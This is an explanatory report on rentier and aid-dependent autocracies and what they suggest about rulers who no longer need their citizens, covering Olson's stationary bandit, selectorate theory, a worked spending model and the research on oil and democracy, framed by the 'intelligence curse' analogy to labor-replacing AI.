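# Rentier and aid-dependent autocracies as evidence on rulers who do not need their citizens

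## Rents, rentier states and the ways a ruler can need people

Research on rentier and aid-dependent autocracies is mainly about how rulers treat people whose taxes and work they can do without. These governments rely on money from abroad, through oil, gas, minerals or foreign aid, so they can pay soldiers and officials, import food and build hospitals or palaces while taking little from the population. Some provide free medical care and public jobs, while others leave most of their people poor. Political scientists have argued since the 1970s about how much the source of the money contributes to either outcome.

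Writers on AI have recently taken up the question because of a possible parallel with oil states. Labor-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that can do most paid work more cheaply than people, might one day let a government live on the earnings of machines, as some governments now live on oil revenue. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this danger the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. Whether the parallel holds depends first on how oil and aid have affected the rulers who lived on them.

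### What a rent is

In economics, rent is income from owning or controlling something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce it. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $80 and costs $4 to find and pump, counting the crew's wages and an ordinary return on the money invested. The remaining $76 is rent. These proportions are plausible. Thomas Stauffer, in a chapter of *The Rentier State* (1987), put rent at 95 to 97 percent of gross receipts for low-cost Middle Eastern oil at the time, and at 80 to 85 percent even for the region's high-cost oil.

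Rent can grow without anyone working harder. The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, took this point from Adam Smith, who argued that high wages and profits cause high prices, while high rent results from high prices. In 2026, for example, the Iran war led Norway's government to raise its forecast of the average crude price from $67 to $91 a barrel and of the state's oil and gas income from $60.7 billion to $78.7 billion, according to MarineLink's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026). To raise another $18 billion from income tax, a government would need its people to earn more or pay a larger share of their earnings.

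### The rentier state

Early in the twentieth century, economists used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in 1970, in a paper on Iran's economic development. Under his definition, which Ross (2001) quotes in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, a rentier state receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". These rents can include Suez Canal tolls and pipeline transit fees as well as oil revenue, and Ross allows that foreign aid to Egypt and Jordan may also count.

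Beblawi narrowed the definition of a rentier state in 1987. Every economy has some rent, so he applied the term only where rent predominates, which he conceded is a matter of judgment. The rent must also come from abroad. Landlords who live off local tenants need those tenants to produce something, whereas money from foreign buyers can sustain a country with hardly any domestic production. Only a few people may be involved in generating the rent, while most distribute or spend it, and the government must be its main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s easily met all these conditions. By Beblawi's figures, oil provided more than 90 percent of their budget revenue and at least 95 percent of their exports, but employed no more than 2 or 3 percent of their workers.

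These conditions exclude many countries. A country that lives on tourism is not a rentier state if most of its people work in tourism. Ross points out that crop exporters do not qualify either, because farming needs many workers, its earnings go mostly to private individuals, and it generally yields no rent. Money that migrants send home does not count because it goes to families and not to the treasury. Malik, in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse*, would widen the concept to include remittances and the rents that governments create by manipulating their own economies. That may be right for explaining the region's economic troubles, but the narrower definition is more useful for studying what rulers need from people, since a ruler who wants a share of remittances still has to get it from the families who receive them.

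Giacomo Luciani, who edited the 1987 volume with Beblawi, also distinguished allocation states from production states. A production state draws its income from the domestic economy, so its revenue falls when a factory closes or a harvest fails and rises when a town grows. An allocation state receives its income from abroad and only has to decide who gets it. On Luciani's account, it can do without an economic policy as long as it has a spending policy. He wrote of such states that "allocation is the only relationship that they need to have with their domestic economy". Gray quotes this passage in *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States* in order to dispute it.

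The difference also affects how a government is organized. To tax people, a state needs rules, collectors, records and at least grudging agreement about how much is fair. *Libya's Revolution Revisited* (1986), a study from MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, describes how little of this an oil government needs. A few professionals negotiate the terms with foreign companies, which in effect collect the revenue.

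The term "rentier state" describes how a government gets its money, while the resource curse is a claim about the consequences. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, defines the curse as the perverse effects of a country's natural resource wealth on its economic, social or political well-being, and traces the phrase in print to a 1993 work by Richard Auty. Most published studies report evidence consistent with some kind of curse, but scholars disagree about the mechanisms and conditions, and a handful argue that there is no curse at all. The two terms also apply to different sets of countries, because a government that lives on foreign aid can be a rentier state without having significant natural resources.

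### Dependence and abundance

Researchers measure resource wealth in dozens of ways, which causes much of the disagreement among them. The two measures that matter most here are resource dependence, the share of a government's revenue that comes from resources, and resource abundance, the rent per head of population. High dependence and high abundance often don't go together.

Iraq's government is far more dependent on oil income than Norway's, although Norway's oil income is far more abundant per person. According to Shafaq News' *Oil revenues anchor 88% of Iraq's 2025 budget*, oil brought the Iraqi government about $83 billion in 2025, or 88 percent of its revenue. That is roughly $1,800 for each of some 46 million people. Norway's expected oil income of $78.7 billion for 2026 comes to about $14,000 for each of some 5.6 million people, but Norway puts its oil income into a fund and spends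 only a little of the fund each year. Moja Norwegia's *Norweski rząd chce zmieniać budżet. Gdzie znalazł środki na nowelizację?* puts planned state spending for 2026 at 2,226 billion kroner, of which 579 billion, or 26 percent, comes from the fund. The comparison is rough because the years differ and the figures measure receipts rather than rents. War prices also raise the Norwegian figure, though the forecast from before the war would still give nearly $11,000 per person.

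The choice of measure can also bias the results. In 2001 Ross ranked countries by fuel exports as a share of the whole economy, which put Nigeria (45 percent) above Saudi Arabia (34 percent) and far above Norway (13 percent). Twelve years later Ross criticized such measures because, if two countries of the same size pump the same amount of oil, the poorer one will export more of it, since its people cannot afford to burn it themselves. Its economy is also smaller, so those exports make up a larger share of it. A country can therefore score high on dependence simply because it is poor, and if a study finds worse clinics in dependent states, the reason may be only that those states are poor.

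A ruler's dependence on rents indicates how little he needs taxpayers, while the abundance of rents indicates how much he could spend on each person if he wanted to.

### Four kinds of need

A ruler may need more from people than taxes. He may need their labor to grow food, run ports and keep the power on. He also needs armed and administrative service from soldiers and police who obey and officials who carry out orders. Finally, he needs acquiescence, meaning that people don't rebel, strike or join a rival, whether or not they approve of him.

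The table places four kinds of government on this list, each with an example. The entries are rough judgments, not measurements.

| Government | Revenue | Labor | Armed and administrative service | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil monarchy (Kuwait) | Very low | Low for citizens' work, high for foreigners' | High | High, above all from citizens |
| Poor petro-dictatorship (Equatorial Guinea) | Very low | Low; foreign firms run the fields | High, from a small circle | Some, mostly enforced by fear |
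| Aid-funded government (Jordan before aid fell in the 1980s) | Partial; patrons pay much of the bill | Middling | High | High, and the patrons' goodwill besides |
| Tax-funded autocracy (China) | High | High | High | High |

Rents remove the needs in the first column and reduce those in the second. They have much less effect on the needs in the third and fourth columns, and may even make them more pressing, since a treasury full of oil money is a better prize for anyone who can seize it.

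Libya under King Idris shows that a ruler who hardly needs his citizens' taxes can still need his army. Within nine years the country went from poverty to being the third-largest oil producer in the Middle East, and by 1968 the government employed 40,000 people out of an active population of 165,000. Idris knew he needed the army, for he built up an elite Eastern Force as a private power base, but a group of officers deposed him without bloodshed on September 1, 1969.

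Libya under Muammar Qaddafi was close to a pure rentier state. Oil accounted for 99.9 percent of income in 1978, by MERIP's figures, and Qaddafi set about dismantling the state bureaucracy as a relic of the monarchy. But when the regime sent "popular committees" to take over offices and factories, his more technically minded colleagues kept them out of the oil industry. Around 100,000 Libyans, many of them among the best educated, had left by the end of 1979. The country still needed workers and relied increasingly on foreigners. Qaddafi also still needed guards. After men from his own ruling council attempted a coup in 1975, he came to rely on a force of 3,000 to 5,000 young militants under his personal control, partly as a check on the regular army.

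The officers of 1969 acted without much popular support, so their coup is strong evidence that oil-funded rulers need the service of a few thousand armed men, but weak evidence that they need anyone else. Gray argues that Gulf rulers, despite their money, have limited power to repress and still depend on a basic level of toleration from the population. Saudi Arabia's population roughly doubled in the three decades after 1980, its oil income per head never returned to the level of the 1970s, and unemployment in the 2000s was officially around 11 percent and probably well above that. The monarchy responded by trying to create jobs that young Saudis would accept. This suggests that it needed their toleration, but Gray infers the need from the response, and a monarchy might also diversify its economy because it expects the oil to run out.

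Iraq in 2026 is a sharper illustration, because its money did fall short. Disruption in the Strait of Hormuz cut its oil exports. From January to May the government took in 33.7 trillion dinars, about four-fifths of it from oil, according to Shafaq News' *Oil generates four-fifths of Iraq's revenue through May*. It spent 25.6 trillion on public employees and 11.4 trillion on social welfare, which together exceeded its entire income, and another 1.6 trillion on investment. By August officials admitted they were struggling to pay staff on time, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iraq's Government Admits Difficulty Paying Salaries on Time* (2026). Millions of Iraqis live mainly on government payments. Iraq holds contested elections, and an autocrat might have cut spending more, but a government that gets most of its money from oil still ran a deficit to keep its people paid. Every ruler in the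 cases above has had at least one of the four needs, and it's hard to think of a ruler anywhere who has had none.

### Neglect or buying off

This leads to two conflicting predictions about rulers with rents. The neglect prediction is that a ruler who gains no revenue from healthy, schooled and productive people will not pay to make them so. He will spend his money on guards, officers who might otherwise depose him, and his family and friends. His state would resemble Luciani's allocation state, except that it would not share its rents generously with citizens. If this prediction is right, people in oil states should have worse health and schooling than people in other states with similar incomes.

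The buying-off prediction assumes that a ruler needs his people to acquiesce. If he cannot give them a say in government, he can give them a share of the rents without taxing anyone. Beblawi describes how this began in Kuwait in the early 1950s, when Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim had the state buy land from notable families at prices that bore little relation to the market. Other Gulf rulers later copied him. Oil wealth also brought government jobs for nearly every citizen who wanted one, along with schooling and health care at little or no charge, usually of adequate quality and sometimes excellent. If the prediction is right, spending on people should rise with rents per head and go first to those who could cause trouble, as Kuwait's land money went to the notables.

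A ruler with rents can buy off some people while neglecting or intimidating others, and a country can switch from one policy to the other. MERIP attributes political order under Qaddafi to intimidation of potential opponents and a general "buying off" of everyone else. Oman moved from neglect to spending after a son deposed his tight-fisted father in 1970. Much depends on how easily a ruler can keep people acquiescent. If they are easy to intimidate and too poor or scattered to organize, rents give him no reason to build clinics. He has both the motive and the means to spend on them where they could organize and rents per head are high.

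## Why a ruler who needs people would treat them better

The neglect prediction and the buying-off prediction start from the same idea, that a ruler looks after people as far as he needs something from them. Written out in steps, the argument from need runs as follows:

1. A ruler cares mainly about his own income and about staying in power.
2. People supply some of what he needs for both: revenue, labor, armed and administrative service, and acquiescence.
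3. Healthy, schooled and secure people supply enough extra to repay what he spends on them, and he could not get it more cheaply by force.
4. He has no other strong reason to treat people well.
5. Rents, or machines, can take the place of what people supply.
6. Therefore a ruler with enough of either will treat people worse than a ruler without.

Economists and political scientists have formally modeled parts of this argument, mostly those about revenue and the danger of overthrow. They assume the ruler is selfish, so their models are not evidence that rulers are selfish. The models do show what else must be true for a selfish ruler with oil money to neglect people.

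### The stationary bandit

The American economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, recalled a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best kind of government because the king owns the country and so looks after it, as the owner of a house fixes bad wiring. Olson was a democrat and disliked the argument, but he thought it had some merit.

Mancur Olson used the example of Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed people heavily and used his army to drive off other bandits. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to bandits who robbed them and left. Olson argued that a roving bandit takes everything he can carry because he gains nothing from what he leaves behind. People who expect such raids produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A "stationary bandit" who settles down and keeps rivals out does better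 by taking a regular share and leaving people a reason to work. He will forbid others to kill or maim them because they pay him taxes. He will also pay for public goods that raise their output enough to justify the cost to him.

Olson's ruler maximizes what he collects in taxes minus what he spends on public goods. How much he spends depends on his share of any increase in national income, which Olson called his "encompassing interest". With a share of one-third, he keeps spending until his last dollar raises national income by three dollars, at which point he only gets his dollar back. Suppose a road would cost $1 million and raise incomes by $2 million. The country would gain, but this ruler wouldn't build the road because he would collect only about $670,000. He also sets taxes at whatever rate brings in the most money. His subjects are better off than under roving bandits, but a good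 deal worse off than they could be.

*The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1996) contains the proofs and also compares the autocrat with an equally selfish ruling majority. A majority earns wages and profits as well as collecting taxes, so when high taxes shrink the economy, it loses earnings as well as revenue. In Olson's example, the tax rate is one-third, the majority earns one-third of national income in the market, and the last dollar of tax shrinks national income by three dollars. The autocrat breaks even, because he loses a dollar of revenue for the dollar he gains. The majority would also lose a dollar of its own earnings, so it would prefer a lower tax. McGuire and Olson show that a majority with a large enough share of market income would take nothing for itself and provide the ideal level of public goods. In their model, people do better the more their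 rulers' income depends on what the whole country produces.

The stationary bandit's restraint depends on two assumptions. He has to expect to stay, since a ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by confiscating anything worth more than a year's tax on it. His income also has to come from what his subjects produce. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough to support both himself and his guards. This low productivity protected hunter-gatherers from conquest, but it is less likely to protect people already living under a ruler who gains nothing from their work and wants the oil beneath them. Economists who have modeled strategic mass killing count low labor productivity among its risk factors.

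Olson also doubted that people would rebel just because they would be better off without their ruler. Each rebel bears the full risk and gets a tiny part of the benefit, so most people wait for others to act. He thought the record from the pharaohs to Saddam Hussein showed that a resolute autocrat can make his people suffer terribly and stay in power. In Olson's theory, then, a ruler looks after his people almost entirely for the revenue they provide. A ruler with oil has another reason to look after them only if he has more to fear from them than Olson supposed.

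### Rents and the danger of overthrow

In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (2004), Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier modeled a ruler who does face overthrow. Their examples include Mobutu's Zaire and Trujillo's Dominican Republic. The ruler maximizes his own consumption over time by taxing groups of producers, who can remove him only if they act together. When one group proposes this to another, he has time to respond by imposing a punitive tax on the group that proposed it and offering the revenue to the other group if it stays loyal.

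A made-up example shows how rents help the ruler. Suppose farmers and traders would each gain 30 from deposing him. If the farmers propose it, he can take 20 from them and offer it to the traders, who will refuse because they would gain more from his fall. With another 15 from oil, he can offer 35, and the traders will accept. The farmers can foresee this, so they never make the proposal, and the ruler goes on exploiting both groups without having to pay the bribe.

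Oil lets this ruler keep people's acquiescence without treating them well, though he still needs taxes and collects them from everyone. This result depends on weak institutions, which let him tax and reward particular groups at will, and on those groups being unable to commit to sticking together. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier expect foreign aid to have the same effect as oil. They also expect kleptocracy where opponents are shortsighted and average productivity is low.

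Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, political scientists at New York University, assume that a leader wants above all to stay in office. In selectorate theory, which they developed with two colleagues, he stays in power as long as he satisfies a winning coalition, the supporters he cannot do without, and he keeps whatever money is left over. The size of the coalition determines how he satisfies it. A leader with $1 million to spend and 100 essential supporters can give each of them $10,000. If he needs a million supporters, he has a dollar for each, and spending the money on a clinic or a road will please them more.

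In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2009), Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extended the argument from rivals who work within the existing system to revolutionaries. They looked at public goods that help people organize, such as freedom of assembly and of information. These freedoms also help people do business, so a leader who lives on taxes loses revenue if he suppresses them, while a leader with oil or aid loses little. *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010) treats the leader's response to the threat of revolution as a choice between buying off potential revolutionaries with more public goods and taking away the goods that let them coordinate. Which option is better for him depends on existing institutions and the source of the government's money.

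Their statistical tests in the 2009 article fit the model. Under revolutionary pressure, governments whose revenue required little labor from citizens tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian, while governments without such revenue tended to expand public goods and democratize. This evidence concerns governments already in trouble, and it bears more on newspapers and public meetings than on vaccination, which does little to help people plan an uprising. A Gulf monarchy with free hospitals and no free press is consistent with their theory. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith later argued, in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2023), that leaders liberalize when the masses are the greater danger and tighten their rule when insiders are. To test this, they estimated the risks of revolution and coup from factors such as the leader's health and experience and the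 state of the economy, and used those risks to predict changes in institutions.

### A worked example

A small formula can include both of a ruler's reasons for spending on people, revenue and risk. The formula is this report's own illustration, which greatly simplifies the published models and uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic.

A ruler spends an amount G on his people. They produce Y(G), which rises with G, and he takes a share t of it. He also gets resource income R, but only if he survives, and his risk of overthrow is p(G). For simplicity, an overthrow costs him only the resource income. He maximizes

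tY(G) + R(1 − p(G)) − G

and keeps spending until one more unit brings back exactly one unit:

tY'(G) + R(−p'(G)) = 1

The first term is the extra tax he collects when another unit of spending makes people more productive. The second is the extra resource income he keeps, on average, because that unit makes his overthrow less likely.

If a ruler faces no threat, takes half of what people produce (t = 0.5) and governs people who produce Y = 20√G, the second term is zero. The first is 5/√G, which equals 1 when G is 25, so he spends 25. He spends the same amount however much oil he has, because R has dropped out of the equation. The best amount for the country as a whole would be 100, so he underspends just as Olson's bandit does, but oil does not make the shortfall worse.

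Suppose instead that people's labor is worth nothing to the ruler but they are dangerous, so that his risk of losing power is p = 0.5e^(−G/50). If he spends nothing, he has an even chance of losing power, and spending lowers the risk at a diminishing rate. With R = 1,000, he spends about 115, which cuts the risk to 5 percent. With R = 100, he spends nothing, because even the first unit would save him no more than it cost. If the people are less dangerous, so that p = 0.05e^(−G/50), he spends nothing even at R = 1,000. The table adds the cases in which their labor keeps its value.

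| Value of people's work | Risk of overthrow if he spends nothing | Resource income R | What he spends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 20√G, half of it his | None | Any amount | 25 |
| Y = 20√G, half of it his | 50% | 100 | About 56 |
| Y = 20√G, half of it his | 50% | 1,000 | About 142 |
| Y = 20√G, half of it his | 5% | 1,000 | About 56 |
| None | 50% | 100 | 0 |
| None | 50% | 1,000 | About 115 |
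| None | 5% | 1,000 | 0 |

More resource income does not reduce spending in any of these cases, and where people are dangerous it can raise spending a lot, because the ruler has more to lose. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, use much the same reasoning to explain why some oil-rich rulers facing organized movements have paid for generous welfare. Spending falls to zero when people's labor is worthless to the ruler and either they pose little threat or the ruler has little to lose.

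The two rulers with R = 1,000 and worthless labor both end up with a 5 percent risk. One spends 115 on his people to get there, while the other's people were never much of a threat. Because the first ruler gains nothing from his people's work, he would close the clinics and hire guards if the guards reduced the risk as much for less than 115.

In the formula, oil adds to R but doesn't reduce the useful work a farmer or nurse can do. Labor-replacing AI would also give a ruler income, but it would reduce what he could gain from people's work. Oil alone moves a ruler down the first four rows of the table, where he always spends something. AI that replaced nearly all labor would move him to the last three.

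### Further assumptions behind neglect in oil states

If oil income alone doesn't make a selfish ruler neglect people, something else must explain why some oil states neglect them. The formal theories that Eibl and Hertog review give two reasons: rulers with rents gain less from economic growth, and they fear what healthier and better-educated citizens might do. The lower gain from growth can arise in two ways, and a country can have one without the other.

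A ruler with oil may stop trying to tax because he is less willing to put up with the trouble of taxing people, who may ask for a say in return. Wealth alone would not change his decision, since spending 25 brings him 50 in taxes however much oil he has. If he lets his share of people's output drop from half to a tenth, his spending in the case without a threat falls from 25 to 1.

The rest of the economy may also shrink. Oil exports tend to push up a country's currency and wages, so its farms and factories lose customers to imports. If people produce half as much as before at every level of spending, the ruler spends about 6 instead of 25. He may tax as heavily as before, but there is less to tax and less reason to invest in the people who produce it.

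Fear of educated citizens reverses the effect of oil. Suppose each unit spent on schools raises the risk of overthrow by a tenth of a percentage point, and there is no other threat. In the formula, a ruler with no oil has nothing at stake, so he still spends 25. With R = 100 he spends about 21, and with R = 1,000 about 6. This is the only one of the three assumptions under which a larger R by itself makes a ruler spend less, so much of the case for neglect depends on it. But the assumption isn't obviously true. Eibl and Hertog point to recent research suggesting that governments can use schools to teach political compliance, if not loyalty. Rulers who believe that have a reason to build more schools.

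### Belief, custom and force

Some rulers do not calculate this way. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that much of Olson's argument assumes something like a profit-maximizer, and that Stalin and Mao were not. Mao's government depended on the grain and labor of China's peasants, so by Olson's logic he had a strong reason to keep them alive. But his policies during the Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions of them, and the state kept exporting grain while they starved.

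Olson gave part of an answer when he wrote that autocrats mostly want military power, prestige and territory, and that satisfying the Soviet dictators took a large share of Soviet output. That explains why a ruler would take so much from people, but not why he would destroy the source of his own income. Olson also conceded that pure self-interest was far too simple an account of human motives, though he expected his results to hold under more realistic ones. They may hold for the typical tax-collecting king, but Mao's case is strong evidence that needing people is not enough to protect them from a ruler with a mistaken theory and nobody to correct him.

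Belief and custom can also lead a ruler to look after people he does not need. A king may hear petitions because his grandfather did, or build hospitals because his religion tells him to care for the sick. Most governments, including autocracies, give some help to people who are too disabled ever to repay it. A skeptic could say that these rulers are buying the acquiescence of the relatives, and that is hard to disprove. But if a ruler cares even a little about his people, the formula needs a third term for that concern, which would remain after their labor had lost its value and they had stopped being dangerous. How large that term would be for an extremely rich ruler is a separate question.

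The models also leave out much of how need affects a ruler's behavior. Need gives him a reason to keep people alive and working, but whether he also treats them decently depends on whether they can leave, refuse or resist, which Olson's theory mostly takes as given. Olson compared the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, but a rancher also fences them in. East Germany badly needed workers, and some 2.7 million people, many of them young and skilled, left between 1949 and 1961. Its government could have tried to make people want to stay, but it built the Berlin Wall to stop them from leaving. Slave owners also needed labor, and they obtained it by force.

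A single figure for spending on "people" doesn't show who receives it. Clinics in the capital and pensions for veterans both count as G, although the clinics may quiet a dangerous crowd while the pensions reward men who already support the ruler. The worked example also leaves out the army, and Olson's warlord arrives with his armed men already loyal. Selectorate theory accounts for this better because it focuses on the supporters a ruler cannot do without. A group of Libya's own officers overthrew King Idris, and it isn't obvious that any amount of spending on villages would have saved him.

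## Whether oil income itself makes rulers less accountable

A ruler is accountable when people can find out what he is doing and punish or remove him for it. Selectorate theory suggests that oil weakens this check, because a ruler funded by oil can close newspapers and ban meetings without losing much revenue. Most big oil exporters outside the rich world are autocracies. But Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when oil was discovered there in 1938. Researchers have therefore tried to establish whether oil changed the politics of such countries or was found in places that were already autocratic.

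### What the claim could mean

Researchers have tested at least three versions of the claim. One is that oil makes autocracies less likely to become democracies. Another is that oil prolongs an autocratic regime, such as a dynasty or a ruling party, by helping it defeat all challengers, including other autocrats. The narrowest is that oil keeps a particular ruler or group in office.

The same event can count against the claim that oil keeps rulers in power and still be consistent with the claim that it prevents democratization. Officers deposed King Idris in 1969 and ended Libya's monarchy, but the country remained an autocracy. Oman's sultan lost his throne to his son in 1970, but the dynasty survived. Iran's 1979 revolution replaced an oil-funded monarchy with a clerical autocracy. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that early studies also confused the claim that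 oil helps autocracies survive with the stronger claim that it makes countries less democratic than they already were.

### The dispute over the statistics

The statistical debate intensified in 2001, when Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and tested whether its fuel exports predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, earlier democracy score, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Reliance on oil at the level of Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points. In his model, new oil lowered scores most in poor countries. A country of 20 million people with an income of $800 a head would lose 0.93 points after finding a field that yielded $10 billion a year, while one with an income of $8,000 a head would lose 0.16.

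Two results in the article pointed to problems that critics later raised. When Ross added a variable for the seven states of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60 percent, though it remained statistically significant. He also reported in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he used country fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with itself at other times. The result therefore rested largely on differences between countries, and countries with oil differ from others in many ways besides oil.

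Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo addressed this weakness in 2011. Their data, from 1800 to 2006, covered many countries from before they had oil. They found that countries did not become less democratic after their oil income rose. They allowed that oil might have helped some dictators, but objected to building "sweeping, law-like statements" on such cases (quoted in Herb 2017, *Ontology and Methodology in the Study of the Resource Curse*).

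Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo had tested the wrong claim. Ross (2015) explains in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* that most scholars had claimed that a high level of oil income helps autocracies last, which can be true even if a rise in income has no such effect. When a dictator's oil income doubles in a year, his country may have no democratic institutions left for him to weaken. He may also need many years of high income to build up the payrolls and reserves that will keep him in power during a crisis.

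Andersen and Ross also argued that oil could not have helped most autocrats before the 1970s, because foreign companies kept much of the rent until governments nationalized the industry. When they added a variable marking the years after 1980 to Haber and Menaldo's models, the finding of no effect disappeared. By Ross's count, autocracies with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies between 1960 and 1979, but after 1979 those without oil were almost three times as likely to do so.

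Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes reported the same timing in 2015. In their data, autocracies with more oil were less likely to democratize from 1980 to 2007, but not from 1947 to 1979. They also found that increases in oil wealth helped autocratic regimes fend off rival autocrats. They pointed out that an important part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis omitted 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never democratized. Ross, whose review describes these exchanges, is a party to the dispute, but omitting those countries would be a serious flaw in any test of whether oil prevents democratization.

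Another possible explanation for the timing is that few poor countries of any kind became democracies before the late 1970s, so there was little democratization for oil to prevent. Smith and Waldner describe a study by Nathan Jensen and Leonard Wantchekon in which reliance on resources made an appreciable difference in Africa only after 1990, when the end of the Cold War pushed governments across the continent toward reform. Well before then, African governments had nationalized much of their oil. Oil may mainly help autocrats resist pressure to democratize, in which case its effect would show up only when they face such pressure.

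Studies of individual rulers support the same conclusion as studies of regimes, and several have found that oil lengthens autocrats' time in office. Andersen and Silje Aslaksen found a similar effect for kimberlite diamonds, whereas alluvial diamonds could shorten an autocrat's tenure. Companies extract kimberlite diamonds from large mines that a government can guard and tax, but anyone with a shovel and a sieve can look for alluvial diamonds in a riverbed. This suggests that rents help a ruler stay in office only if he can control them.

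A meta-analysis by Anar Ahmadov combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil had a negative and robust effect on democracy. That makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from one odd dataset, but most of the studies could share an error, which their design makes hard to rule out. Comparing a country with itself over time removes the influence of its permanent features, such as its colonial past, but can miss an effect that builds up over decades. Researchers can detect a slow effect by comparing oil states with other states, but they may then mistake the effects of other differences for the effect of oil.

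### Weak states and Gulf monarchies

Two criticisms offer specific accounts of those other differences. Menaldo (2016) argues that weak institutions come first. Governments that cannot sustain a modern, diversified economy fall back on oil and mining, and the same weakness leads to autocracy, war and poor public services. He calls this an "institutions curse" and thinks oil does weak states some good.

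Ross answers that bad government reduces oil production, because investors avoid countries that might seize their property or descend into war. Per square kilometer, rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining as developing countries. He argues that if oil had no effect on politics, troubled countries should produce less of it than others.

Both could be right. Weak states may attract few drilling rigs and still depend heavily on oil because little else in their economies grows. Menaldo's objection is therefore stronger against studies that measure oil as a share of exports or of the economy, including the 2001 article, than against those that use oil income per person, as Ross's later work does.

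Smith and Waldner argue that the political resource curse is overwhelmingly a matter of the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small ones on its eastern shore create survivorship bias. Without oil and British protection, Kuwait or Qatar might well have been absorbed by a larger neighbor, as the emirate of Asir was by Saudi Arabia. A dataset of sovereign states includes the small monarchies that survived and omits those that did not, so oil would be correlated with autocracy even if it had never stopped a country from democratizing. When Smith and Waldner correct for this bias, they find no evidence of a political resource curse.

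Smith and Waldner see a mixed record elsewhere. Latin American oil producers and Indonesia became democratic, while most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled. They even suggest that oil has helped some new democracies last.

This is a strong criticism of the claim that oil prevents democratization. It is a weaker criticism of the claim that oil keeps particular groups in office, since a ruling family that owes its independence to oil has kept its position because of oil. The pattern also extends beyond the Gulf. Ross notes that Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia all had a lot of oil and no democratic transition between 1960 and 2008, and that no country with more oil and gas income per head than Mexico had successfully democratized since 1960. Mexico and Indonesia are therefore weak evidence about the effects of much higher oil income.

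The best-supported claim is that, since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely than others to become democracies. Oil probably contributed to this, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. It is less clear whether oil weakens existing democracies. Some studies find that it stabilizes them, others find no effect, and a few find that it harms only the poorer or weaker ones.

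### Whether untaxed people demand less

The best-known explanation for why oil would make rulers less accountable is that people who pay no tax do not ask what happens to public money. In the 2001 study, Ross found that countries more reliant on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic. Controlling for this reliance reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent, so on this rough test taxation explained only a small part of the effect. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he looked two or three years after a change in taxes instead of one. Ross also quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had led people to demand that governments account for their spending. Heavy taxes there had provoked revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

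Comparing people within a country allows a closer look, because they live under the same national government. In surveys from 15 African countries, Eoin McGuirk found that where resource rents rose, people saw less tax enforcement and expressed less demand for democratic government, though this is still a correlation. Laura Paler ran a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Blora, a district on Java in Indonesia. Ross reports that a treatment about taxation led people to monitor officials more, while one about windfall revenue did not.

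Lucy Martin tested the idea with games in Uganda. One player acted as leader and decided how much of a common fund to share with the others. They could then give up some of their own money to punish him, and were more willing to do this when the fund came from a tax on their earnings than when it came from outside. Martin argues that losing money they have held upsets people more than missing out on money they never had.

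Other experiments, in Ghana and Uganda, found that people reacted to oil money much as they did to tax money. Mahdavi (2019), in *Do carbon dividends decrease political participation?*, acknowledges this conflict, then examines what people do when they receive oil money directly. In the 1970s Alaska used oil revenue to pay long-term residents aged 65 or over a bonus of $100 a month. Officials processed applications in batches rather than strictly in order of arrival, so some people who applied before the November 1976 election received their first payment before it and others just after.

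Among 448 registered voters, those who got the money before the election were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to vote. In Fairbanks, 12 of the 20 people paid early voted, compared with 30 of the 35 paid later. Mahdavi suggests that the early recipients could afford to do something they preferred to voting, such as taking a trip, but he has no data on how they spent the money.

This result is striking but provides little evidence about taxation. Everyone in the sample lived under the same tax system, and the people paid later were also about to receive oil money, so the comparison shows only how the timing of a check may affect one election. The sample is also small and elderly, and Mahdavi had no record of whether these people had voted before. Cash programs in Mexico and elsewhere have raised turnout, perhaps because voters there credited a party or a politician with the money.

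Brazil offers a better test of what oil money does for incumbents. A 1997 national law divides oil royalties among municipalities by a formula based on geography, population and oil prices, none of which a mayor controls. Offshore wells also bring little business to most coastal towns, so their main local effect is on the municipal budget. *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse* (Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu 2026) follows 939 coastal municipalities through four elections from 2000 to 2012. More royalties made mayors more likely to win reelection, at least where local institutions were weak. In those places, mayors hired more public employees and spent more on administration and on their campaigns, and turnout rose.

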